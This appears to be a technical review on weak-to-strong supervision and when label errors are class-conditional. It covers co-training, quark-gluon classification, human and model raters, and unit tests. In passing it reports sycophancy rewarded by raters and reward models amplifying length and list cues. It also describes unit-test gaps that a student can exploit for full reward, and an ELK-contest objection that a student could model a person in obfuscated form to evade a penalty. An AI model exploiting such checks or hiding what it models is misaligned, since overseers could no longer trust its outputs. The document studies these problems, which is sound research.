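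| Truth | Supervisor's mistake | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 1.5u + z | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 2.5u + z + 2v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs, weak labels and student are the same in both worlds, yet training on those labels makes the student worse than its supervisor in one world and better in the other. This resembles Im and Grigas's example, in which the same labels are consistent with two different truths, but the supervisor here is deterministic.

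A few true labels can be enough to choose among m supervisors, because the choice requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has. These results require a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, which is true of least-squares probes but not of fully fine-tuned language models.

### Do similar models teach each other less?

If a student gains by filtering out its supervisor's errors, it might gain more from a supervisor that thinks differently. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are, adjusting for the overlap that their accuracies would produce by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts the measure is

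similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a supervisor is 78% accurate, an untrained student is 90% accurate, and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.10 = 72.4% of answers. If the observed figure is 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) = 0.28. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities.

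Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The accuracy gap between supervisor and student accounted for much of this correlation, which weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the gap but was still statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes smaller gains.

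Goel and colleagues also compared each weakly trained student with a copy trained on true labels. Where the copy was right and the supervisor was wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it did not reproduce many of the supervisor's errors. Where the copy was wrong and the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this second figure to knowledge transferred from the supervisor. Some of it could be luck, since two training runs of the same model often disagree on borderline cases.

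If the supervisor passes on knowledge, its student could become more accurate than one trained on true labels. The students in this study averaged 75.1% accuracy at the start and 82.5% after training on their supervisors' labels. Copies trained on the true labels averaged 86.3%, but a student that correctly answered every question that either its copy or its supervisor got right would have reached 89.2%.

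A student can learn a supervisor's errors even if its own errors were different before training. Class-conditional noise would make the supervisor's mistakes unrelated to the student's within each true class, so strong similarity within a class before training is evidence against the condition. Low similarity doesn't establish the condition, because a student can still learn the errors during training. In the experiment with errors on the longest prompts, nothing would have led an untrained student to make those mistakes, but it learned them quickly.

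### Larger students and more capable supervisors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even without early stopping. Larger students should be better able to copy their supervisor because they have more capacity, but Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited.

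EleutherAI's explanation is that pretraining gives the student a prior that favours the truth, even though the weak labels are stronger evidence for the weak model's rules of thumb. The labels would then mainly pick out one of the concepts the student already has. With enough labels, the evidence should eventually outweigh the prior, which fits the students that improved at first and then began to copy the weak labels.

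This advantage may not last with human supervisors. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a very capable student may already represent human errors well. Burns and colleagues call this imitation saliency and warn that it may make their results too optimistic. Their test with the weak label in the prompt shows how much a student could lose if imitation became trivial, although human errors are harder to predict than a label the student can read.

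Better supervisors may not help either, if the student finds their mistakes harder to tell from the truth. Among 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for chance agreement. This doesn't conflict with the finding about larger students, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability from different developers, whereas Burns and colleagues compared strong students with much weaker supervisors. Together, the findings suggest that errors are hardest to filter out when supervisor and student are close in ability.

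### Learning which labels to trust

Predictable errors are dangerous when a student learns from weak labels alone, but someone with a few true labels can use that predictability to remove the errors. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal state just after it answers, whether its label is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores weak labels on a different dataset. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

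On multiple-choice questions, the network separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.92, and 98% of the labels it selected were right. Class-conditional errors wouldn't be predictable in this way among examples of the same true class, so these errors were far from class-conditional.

The table gives percentage accuracy for three of the pairs. The first two rows are averages over five multiple-choice datasets, and the last is for mathematical problems.

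| Weak model | Its accuracy | Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 43.1 | OLMo2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.6 | Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.3 | Qwen3 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |

Trusted labels worked almost as well as true ones. Of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, five showed no statistically significant difference, trusted labels did better in one, and true labels did better in two. But these students were far ahead of their supervisors before training. The 14-billion-parameter student would have had a PGR of 0.78 without training, and random weak labels would have raised it to 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement over the untrained student. By that measure, random weak labels recovered 87% of the benefit of true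 labels for this student but only 12% for the OLMo2 student.

Filtering without true labels has been less successful. EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the student's internal features and the weak labels, then dropped the 10% of examples where classifier and label disagreed most. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than those trained on all the weak labels. Without true labels, there is no direct way to tell whether a disagreement is the supervisor's mistake or the classifier's, whereas a trust function is trained on examples where the supervisor's mistakes are known.

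True labels can also help after training. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on weak labels, then used true labels to fit a linear probe to the models' internal features. The probe reached 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of probe on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had still made the models' features separate the true classes better.

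Trust functions worked on new datasets with the same format but did worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. They also need access to the supervisor's internal state, which isn't available when the supervisor is a person.

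## Can withholding the supervisor's evidence make its errors independent?

A weak model's errors can't be class-conditional if the student reads the same text. But if the supervisor labels from evidence Z that the student never sees, its errors can be class-conditional even when they are completely systematic. This requires Z to be independent of the student's input X given the true label Y, which is a demanding condition.

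### Two views of the same case

Suppose the supervisor looks only at Z. The chance that it rejects a correct answer x is

P(Ỹ = −1 | Y = +1, X = x) = Σz P(Ỹ = −1 | Z = z) · P(Z = z | Y = +1, X = x)

The first factor doesn't involve x. If Z and X are independent given Y, the second factor equals P(Z = z | Y = +1), so the sum is the same number, ρ+, for every x. The same steps give a constant ρ− for wrong answers.

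Suppose a supervisor judges 1,000 arguments, 600 of them sound, only by the author's reputation. It accepts every argument by a well-known author and rejects the rest. Well-known authors wrote 420 of the sound arguments and 40 of the unsound ones, so the supervisor rejects 30% of sound arguments and accepts 10% of unsound ones. These are the flip rates of the running example, and the supervisor is again 78% accurate.

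If a flexible student sees both the names and the arguments, it learns to copy the supervisor and is 78% accurate too.

Suppose the names are removed from the student's input and the labels stay the same. If sound arguments by well-known and unknown authors read alike, and so do unsound ones, the supervisor's errors look to the student like random flips at rates of 0.3 and 0.1. The student learns η̃ = 0.6η + 0.1, which preserves the true ranking. If the text also always shows whether an argument is sound, the student gets every argument right. In Li and Cai's terms, the student filters out the supervisor's errors because it no longer has a feature that can represent them.

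The derivation doesn't depend on how capable or similar the two models are. The supervisor could even be a copy of the student, as long as it reads different evidence.

If the supervisor also reads the argument, its flip rate may still vary with what the student sees, even when the authors' names are hidden from the student. Suppose the supervisor distrusts long arguments. It rejects 20% of long sound arguments by well-known authors and 80% of those by unknown authors. For short sound arguments, the rates are 0% and 60%. If half of the sound arguments of each length come from well-known authors, hiding the names averages out the effect of reputation, but the flip rate still depends on length: it is 50% for long sound arguments and 30% for short ones.

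### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998) made the original form of this argument in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. They wanted to learn from unlabelled data, and their task was to pick out course home pages from the websites of university computer science departments. Each page has two views, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. They assume that either view alone is enough to classify a page correctly and that the two views are independent given the page's class.

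A "weakly useful predictor" on one view supplies rough labels for the other. For some ε that isn't vanishingly small, the predictor must accept at least a share ε of all pages, and the probability that an accepted page is positive must exceed the probability for all pages by at least ε. The paper's example is a rule that accepts pages containing the word "handouts".

Suppose the word appears on 5% of pages, 60% of those are course pages, and 22% of all pages are course pages. Only the last figure comes from their data. Using the rule to label pages for a student that reads the links gives

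ρ+ = 1 − (0.60 × 0.05)/0.22 = 0.864

ρ− = (0.40 × 0.05)/0.78 = 0.026

The rule misses most course pages, but the rates sum to 0.89, which is still below 1. In general, let c be the share of pages that the rule accepts, q the share of those that are positive, and p the share of all pages that are positive. Then

ρ+ + ρ− = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) ≤ 1 − 4ε²

The inequality holds because c and q − p are both at least ε and p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. This proves their theorem that if a student can efficiently learn a family of rules for one view under symmetric noise, it can also learn them from unlabelled pages and a weakly useful predictor on the other view. With the "handouts" rule, the student would need about 80 times as much data as with true labels, but unlabelled pages are easy to collect.

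The theorem builds on a method for symmetric noise, so Blum and Mitchell first make the two rates equal by adding noise. In the running example, changing a random sixth of the negative labels to positive moves the rates from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.25 for both classes. This also returns the correct threshold to 1/2, but reduces the slope from 0.6 to 0.5.

If the rates are unknown, Blum and Mitchell try different numbers of changes and compare the resulting classifiers on separate noisy data. In an extended version, they warn against using ordinary error for this comparison. In their "handouts" example, a classifier that rejects every page disagrees with 5% of the labels, while a perfect classifier disagrees with 21%. They instead give the two labelled groups equal weight, which amounts to using balanced error.

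The experiment used 1,051 hand-labelled pages from four universities, with 263 held out for testing. Two simple word-based classifiers, one for each view, started with 3 labelled course pages and 9 other labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier took a small pool of unlabelled pages and labelled the four it was most confident about, one as a course page and three as other pages. Both classifiers then retrained on the enlarged set. The table gives percentage error on the test pages, averaged over five runs.

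| Training | Page words | Link words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

Always answering "not a course page" would give an error of 22%. Co-training roughly halved the error of the page classifier but barely helped the link classifier, perhaps because links contain few words.

Each classifier also trained on its own confident labels, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the theorem. Blum and Mitchell didn't compare co-training with a classifier that learns only from its own labels, and they say more experiments are needed to find out what caused the improvement.

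They also doubt the independence assumption, though it seems plausible at first because different people write a page and the links to it. If the assumption held, any text found on course pages could appear with any link text that points to course pages. The unlabelled data would then form two separate groups of pages, and the student would only have to find out which group was which. Few real collections of pages are likely to divide this way.

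### A weaker condition, at a price

Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replace independence with a much weaker condition called expansion. Suppose each classifier is confident about some of the positive pages and abstains on the rest. If only one classifier is confident about a page, its label can help train the other. Expansion requires the set of such pages to be at least a fixed fraction of the size of the smaller of two groups, the pages on which both classifiers are confident and the pages on which neither is. This must hold no matter which pages the classifiers are confident about.

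For example, suppose positive pages form many clusters by their text and many by their links. Under independence, a page in one text cluster could be in any link cluster. Expansion can hold even if each text cluster is connected to only three link clusters, as long as no group of clusters is nearly cut off from the rest. A label for one page then spreads to its text cluster, then to three link clusters, and so on. Reaching every cluster this way takes many rounds, whereas one round is enough under independence.

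Balcan and colleagues' condition is easier to meet than independence, but their theorem also requires classifiers that are never "confident but wrong", so it loses the tolerance of wrong labels that made independence attractive here. The theorem doesn't cover the supervisor who goes by reputation, who is confident and wrong about 22% of arguments. The expansion bound of Lang and colleagues, which generalises co-training, allows wrong labels but needs a robust student.

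Balcan and colleagues also simulated co-training when 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the connections lead to a cluster of the wrong class. In each case, the classifiers quickly accepted a larger share of the positives, and later wrongly accepted more negatives. Overall accuracy therefore rose at first and then fell, so anyone using the method has to know when to stop.

*TRiCo* (2025), a method for learning from partly labelled image sets, passes each image through two separately trained encoders. Like earlier work, it treats their outputs as approximately independent given the label, because the encoders differ in design and training. But both encoders receive the same pixels, so a blurred image is likely to be hard for both.

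### When the text gives the author away

An argument can still contain clues to its author after the name is removed. For example, well-known authors may write in a more polished style. Suppose each argument is either polished or plain, and style is the only clue to the author once you know whether the argument is sound. The table shows how this leak affects a flexible student with unlimited data.

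| Polished: well-known authors | Polished: unknown authors | Sound polished arguments rejected | Sound plain arguments rejected | Student's accuracy if the text settles the truth | η of a polished argument that ties with a plain one at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 50% | 26% | 35% | 100% | 0.68 |
| 80% | 40% | 18% | 56% | 81% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78% | none |

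In the third row, 408 of the 600 sound arguments are polished and 192 are plain. The supervisor rejects those from unknown authors, which are 72 of the polished arguments (18%) and 108 of the plain ones (56%). Since most of the plain sound arguments have negative labels, the student rejects all 192 at a threshold of 1/2. Its performance gap recovered falls from 1 to 0.13.

If the text determines whether an argument is sound, the student still ranks arguments correctly even with this leak, and a threshold of 0.4 would make every decision correct. But if the text leaves soundness uncertain, the student can rank arguments badly. For example, it gives a plain argument with an 80% chance of being sound the same score as a polished one with a 27% chance. The small leak in the second row distorts the ranking much less, because it reorders only arguments with fairly similar posteriors.

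With a sample of arguments already known to be sound or unsound, we can test whether the text gives away the author's reputation by training a classifier to guess it, separately for sound and unsound arguments. If the classifier does better than always guessing the more common reputation, the text contains a clue. Even if it doesn't, a stronger student may still find one.

Students readily learn to use such clues. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained models on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, with a reliable annotation of the answer included in the input. When the annotation later pointed to a wrong option, the models almost always chose it. Without annotations they still answered 72–78% of questions correctly, so testing a student on anonymous arguments might not show that it had learned to trust names. In most experiments that varied the annotation's reliability during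 training, models depended more on annotations that had been more reliable.

### Difficulty as a shared cause

Two views can be dependent even if neither contains any part of the other. Suppose the supervisor judges each argument from a referee's report, while the student reads the argument itself. Referees write vaguer reports on hard arguments, so the supervisor misjudges 40% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. The student can often see that an argument is hard, so the flip rate varies with the student's input X, and the ranking can reverse.

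In this case the views are independent given both truth and difficulty, but not given truth alone. The flips are class-conditional among arguments of the same difficulty, so if someone can sort the arguments by difficulty, each group can be corrected separately. In the earlier example of a reversal, a hard case had a noisy posterior of 0.58 and an easy one 0.66. Correcting each with its own group's flip rates gives (0.58 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.9 and (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7, which restores the true order. This requires knowing each group's flip rates and having no other shared cause of error within the groups.

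Shared causes of error also make it risky to check one supervisor against another. Suppose two supervisors are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If a shared cause makes both answer the same 15% of questions wrongly, and their other errors are independent, they are right only 83% of the time when they agree. *JABER* (2026), a method for quality control in data annotation, assumes that judgments are independent only given the biases that annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses. It therefore doesn't treat repeated agreement as independent evidence that a label is correct.

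### What the student can no longer see

Blum and Mitchell's theorem assumes that each view is enough to determine the truth. Otherwise, hiding Z also hides information about Y that isn't in X. The student then recovers only the best ranking available from X, which may be much worse than the best ranking from both views.

Suppose that, judging by the text alone, each of 1,000 arguments has a 60% chance of being sound. A well-known author raises this chance to 91%, and an unknown author lowers it to 33%. A student that uses only the text, with the right threshold, accepts all 1,000 arguments and makes 400 mistakes. The supervisor, which uses only the author's reputation, makes 220.

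The performance gap recovered would hide this failure. A student trained on true labels sees the same texts and is also 60% accurate, so the formula gives (60 − 78)/(60 − 78) = 1. The student appears to have recovered the whole gap, yet it is 18 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor. An experiment that withholds evidence therefore also needs to report the accuracies and compare the student with one trained on both views with true labels.

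One remedy is to bring Z back after training. If the views are independent given Y, we can multiply the odds from the text by the likelihood ratio from the name. Well-known authors are seven times as common among sound arguments as among unsound ones, so a well-known name raises odds of 1.5 to 1 to 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91%. Blum and Mitchell's combined classifier used a similar calculation and had an error of 5.0%, compared with 6.2% for the page classifier alone.

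The supervisor's evidence may also bear on a slightly different question from the student's. For example, it might show whether an argument's conclusion is true, while the student has to learn whether the argument is sound. In their extended version, Blum and Mitchell show that the student can still learn to answer its own question if the two answers agree often enough and the views are otherwise independent. Suppose each answer is positive half the time and the two agree in 90% of cases. If the flip rates on the supervisor's question are 0.3 and 0.1, the slope is 0.6 for that question but 0.48 for the student's. The student then needs 4.3 times as much data as with true labels, instead of 2.8 times.

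### Classification without labels

Particle physicists use the same identity to learn to tell quark jets from gluon jets. A jet is the spray of particles produced when a quark or a gluon flies out of a collision. Real jets come without labels, and simulations of them are imperfect, but some kinds of collision produce a larger share of quark jets than others.

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, train a classifier to tell which of two mixed samples a jet came from. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of quark jets in the two samples, with f₁ larger. For a jet with features x, let L be the ratio of its probability among quark jets to its probability among gluon jets. The same ratio for the two samples is

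(f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)

This always increases with L, so the best classifier for telling the samples apart also ranks jets correctly by how likely they are to be quark jets. Training doesn't require f₁ or f₂. As Metodiev and colleagues note, the problem is mathematically equivalent to learning from labels flipped at class-dependent rates. Here Z is the type of collision, X is the jet's structure, and the noisy label is the sample's name.

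Here, the independence condition means that quark jets look the same in both samples, and so do gluon jets. Metodiev and colleagues tested the method on simulated jets described by five features. With 150,000 training jets in two samples, one 80% quark jets and the other 20%, the classifier did about as well as one trained on true labels. But they made the samples by mixing pure sets of quark and gluon jets, so the condition was guaranteed to hold. In real collisions, how a quark jet looks also depends slightly on what else the collision produced, a problem the researchers left to later work.

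The classifier still needs a threshold, which is set using two smaller samples with known quark shares. Suppose these shares are 80% and 20%, and the classifier accepts 74% of the jets in the first sample and 26% in the second. Each sample gives one equation, and solving the two shows that the classifier accepts 90% of quark jets and 10% of gluon jets.

*Anomaly Detection for Physics Analysis and Less than Supervised Learning* (2020) reports that the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider was the first to use the method in a physics analysis. CMS used it to select collisions that produced top and bottom quarks, where the background is very hard to simulate.

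The same idea can be used to look for unknown particles. A new heavy particle that decays into two jets would appear as an excess of collisions near one value of the jets' combined mass. The ATLAS Collaboration (2020), in *Dijet resonance search with weak supervision using √s=13 TeV pp collisions*, trained networks to distinguish collisions in one window of combined mass from those in the neighbouring windows, using only the masses of the two individual jets. If a window contained a new particle, the network could learn which jet masses were typical of it; otherwise, the network's selection would be essentially random.

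A leak could be serious here, because a network that learned to recognise the combined mass might create a false excess. Individual jet masses vary somewhat with the combined mass, so the researchers replaced each jet's mass with its rank among the jet masses in the same window. They also tested the procedure on simulated collisions and on real ones where they expected little signal, and saw no false excesses.

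The search found no significant sign of a new particle. When the researchers added simulated particles to the real data, the networks picked out collisions with jet masses close to the right values. For some combinations of masses, the search was up to ten times as sensitive as a general search for pairs of jets, but for others it was less sensitive than earlier searches. *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024), from CMS, also uses mass windows this way.

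*Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) describes a later search and calls the need for near-independence the main drawback of the first approach, because it limits how many features the classifier can use. The new search used data from neighbouring windows to model how the features change with combined mass, and corrected for the change before training. The classifier could then also use measures of the jets' internal structure. The search again found no significant excess. Physicists can make this correction because they measure Z, the combined mass, and the features vary smoothly with it. An author's reputation and the wording of an argument usually have no such smooth relation.

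### Language models

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that withhold a language-model supervisor's evidence from its student. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025), a language model labels texts for two classifiers that then train together, but each example is a single text and none of it is hidden from the classifiers. A simple, direct test would be to have a model label arguments from information about their authors, then train one student on the text alone and another on the text and the author information. Both students would learn from the same labels, so any consistent difference between them would come from their inputs.

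Another approach is to penalise a student for modelling its supervisor, which wouldn't require hiding any evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe proposals of this kind from a contest on getting models to report what they know. One is to train a second model to predict human behaviour from the student's internal state, and to penalise the student if the predictions are accurate. But an honest student could be penalised too, because its internal state also helps to predict a person who is usually right. Measuring accuracy separately within each true class would solve this, though it requires true labels. The Alignment Research Center also objects that a student could simulate the person in a deliberately obfuscated form.

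*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does the opposite, giving the student more information about its supervisor. During training, the student receives a description of the evaluator and learns to match its responses to that evaluator. At deployment, it receives a description of an ideal evaluator instead. This is meant to make the student associate systematic errors with the first description and drop them when the description changes. But if the supervisor judged only by reputation, the labels would contain no information about soundness beyond what the author's name conveys, so the student would have to rely on what it already knew about good arguments.

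## Which kinds of supervision come close to the condition?

Whether a supervisor's errors are class-conditional depends on what causes them. The condition can hold only if, among examples with the same true class, the student's input gives no information about that cause.

Some kinds of supervision need only a line:

- A small model that reads the same text as the student fails the test, because the text itself determines its mistakes.
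- A supervisor with separate evidence passes if, within each class, the student's input carries no trace of that evidence.
- Labels from later outcomes, such as whether a repaired machine broke down again, pass if only luck separates the outcome from the truth, and fail if something in the input, such as the machine's age, makes unrelated breakdowns more likely.

### Human raters

People who judge answers usually read the same text as the student, so the student can see most of what misleads them, such as an answer's length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

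Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured errors on correct and wrong answers separately. They gave high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment of whether an answer was right. Each participant saw four correct and four wrong answers, and 25 people took part in each of five conditions. The published precision and recall imply these flip rates:

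| What participants saw | Correct answers rejected (ρ+) | Wrong answers accepted (ρ−) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 39% | 53% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 35% | 52% |
| Answer and the full reasoning | 24% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 25% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 32% | 47% |

When people were shown a supporting argument, they accepted 14 percentage points more of the correct answers and 5 points more of the wrong ones. Each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so the second difference could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that such arguments persuade people without informing them, but the results are also consistent with the arguments informing them a little.

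Any one row of the table could describe class-conditional noise, but the noise is not class-conditional if the training set mixes rows. Suppose some answers come with a supporting argument and others don't. An answer without an argument that is certainly correct gets a noisy posterior of 0.61. An answer with an argument and only a 20% chance of being correct gets 0.58 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.614, so the student ranks it higher.

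People also tend to favor assistants that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones. In both, participants rated a sycophantic assistant's replies 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

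These studies measure approval, which becomes a label error only when someone uses it as a proxy for something else, such as accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured both by giving GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and testing each version on benchmarks and on people. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. About 400 people discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the versions, and they rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, so the study doesn't give a flip rate, but it does suggest that training on user satisfaction would penalise accuracy.

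Raters who aren't the user may behave differently. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), people compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in how sycophantic they were. They chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time, perhaps because the flattery was aimed at somebody else.

The same study suggests how a student picks up a visible cue. In 2,500 comparisons used to train reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. They weren't necessarily wrong, since a list may make an answer better. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues varied one cue at a time, the reward models relied on the cues in a way that people did not. Averaged over length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, having more of the cue correlated with winning at +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Some of that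 gap may come from differences between these raters and the ones who labelled the training data.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), training on human preferences can greatly amplify a slight preference for length. The paper also describes two earlier methods that weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model less accurate overall. Both more than doubled its failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer. Length is partly a sign of quality and partly a cause of error, and the labels alone don't separate the two.

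People also respond to other visible cues. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators gave credit to dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. Even careless votes aren't necessarily random. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public collection of votes on model responses, warns that some voters may go by length, tone or formatting without reading both responses carefully.

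### Close calls

Raters also make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal in quality. The student can often see that a pair is close, but this kind of error may do no harm. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates raters whose chance of choosing correctly is a logistic function of the gap between the options. They would be wrong 12% of the time when the gap is 2 and 38% when it is 0.5. These flips are boundary-consistent, so they preserve both the ranking and the decisions.

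That changes if the raters also like length. Suppose they value a longer answer as much as one extra unit of quality. A longer answer that is worse by 0.5 then wins 62% of the time. The more likely label for that pair is wrong, and collecting more labels makes a majority vote more likely to pick it.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair of responses from their lengths and how predictable their wording is to a language model. Its length features stay the same if the two responses swap places, so they can account for raters who make more mistakes on long pairs, but not for raters who favour whichever response is longer.

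It is hard to tell how many human preference labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on each of two public datasets and counts every label that differs from the model's prediction as a mistake. This gives estimated error rates of 25% for the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF and 20% for the summarisation dataset TL;DR. The paper notes that these counts mix suspected errors with pairs that are hard to judge. The method also can't find a bias that the reward model has learned from the labels, because the model's predictions then match the biased labels.

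### Causes that only the rater sees

The student never sees some of the information that influences raters. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. The researchers told some participants that people had written the comments, told others that AI had been involved, and gave a control group no information about the source. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 among participants told that people had written them and 2.40 in the control group. Sound comments got similar ratings in every group.

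This resembles the supervisor who judged arguments by the author's reputation. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so a student that saw only the comments couldn't infer which ones had carried the flattering label. On a real website, the writing style might reveal the source. Hiding the source also doesn't remove other causes of error, such as some fallacies being harder to spot than others.

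A hidden cause can still produce errors that the student can predict. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels suggested by a model, and their attitudes to AI, which the student doesn't see, affected how they responded. Suppose that 40% of annotators accept every suggestion and the rest catch every mistake. The final label is then wrong in 40% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, and in no others. If the model that made the suggestions read the same text as the student, the student can learn where the suggestions go wrong. This example fails the condition because the hidden cause doesn't affect all cases of a class equally.

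### Model judges

A model judge with a fixed rubric reads the same text as the student. If it doesn't sample its verdicts, the text determines them, so the short proof about weak models applies to it too. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models used as judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A rubric may remove some such errors, but it can also make the remaining ones more regular. If one criterion is "cites sources", for example, the judge may reward irrelevant citations every time.

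The influence of length also varies with what the judge is assessing. *REPA* (2025) counted how often judges of Russian-language text chose the longer of two responses. When the judges assessed how well a response followed the request, most of them chose the longer one between 35% and 53% of the time. When they assessed relevance, one judge reached 57%. These counts don't show how often the longer response was better, so they aren't error rates. *BiasScope* (2026) lists other tendencies found in a small model, including a preference for dramatic wording and a tendency to be swayed by irrelevant information. The student can see all of these features in the text.

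Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and source labels to three model judges, and the source labels made little difference to their ratings. This helps accuracy, but it removes an error whose cause the student might not have seen. Replacing people with model judges could therefore reduce the number of wrong labels while making the remaining errors easier for the student to learn.

### Automatic checkers and unit tests

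Automatic checkers are very reliable when there is only one way to write the answer. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on answers that were option letters or integers, and the two agreed on 99.96–100% of them. Both could still make the same error, for example if the reference answer was wrong. The paper doesn't extend this result to symbolic answers or to answers that depend on conditions.

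For answers like these, the format can cause checking errors. A simple checker might reject "0.5" because the reference is "1/2". Among correct answers to that question, the checker's flip rate is 1 for decimals and 0 for fractions. A student trained on these labels to judge answers will learn that decimals are wrong. In reinforcement learning, where the student writes the answers itself, it will learn to use fractions, which doesn't make its answers less correct.

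Accepting wrong answers is more serious. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list, and the unit tests never try an empty list. A program that crashes only on an empty list always passes, while a program with a fault that the tests cover always fails. If programs of the first kind make up 10% of the wrong ones, ρ− is 0.1, as in the running example, but the errors aren't random. The student can detect the cause in its own code, and training gives these programs the full reward.

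Some test failures have causes outside the code, such as a busy machine that makes a program time out. Even these failures depend partly on the input, because a slow program is more likely to time out than a fast one.

### Clerical slips and pooled raters

Random clerical slips, such as pressing the wrong button, come closest to the condition because they don't depend on the text being labeled. If 2% of labels flip this way in each class, the student needs only about 9% more data. A 2025 blog post about the work of Burns and colleagues compares such errors to typos in a textbook. A student who considers only grammatical sentences can't reproduce most of the typos, and so learns almost as if someone had corrected them.

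Pooling several raters' judgments removes their independent errors but leaves the biases they share. Suppose 90% of wrong answers are ordinary and 10% are persuasive. Each rater accepts an ordinary wrong answer 20% of the time and a persuasive one 60% of the time, and raters judge any given answer independently of one another. The table shows what happens to the wrong answers under majority vote.

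| Raters per answer | Ordinary ones accepted | Persuasive ones accepted | All wrong answers accepted | Share of these errors on persuasive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 57% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 85% | 8.5% | over 99% |

Pooling raters' labels pushes each answer's flip rate towards 0 if most raters are right about that answer and towards 1 if most are wrong. The labels become more accurate overall, but the remaining errors become more concentrated on the answers that most raters get wrong, and so further from class-conditional.

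Pooling mainly reduces how much data a student needs. A flexible student with unlimited data gains nothing from pooling at the usual threshold of 1/2, because training on single verdicts already leads it to the majority view of each kind of answer. In every row of the table, this student accepts all the persuasive wrong answers and rejects the ordinary wrong ones.

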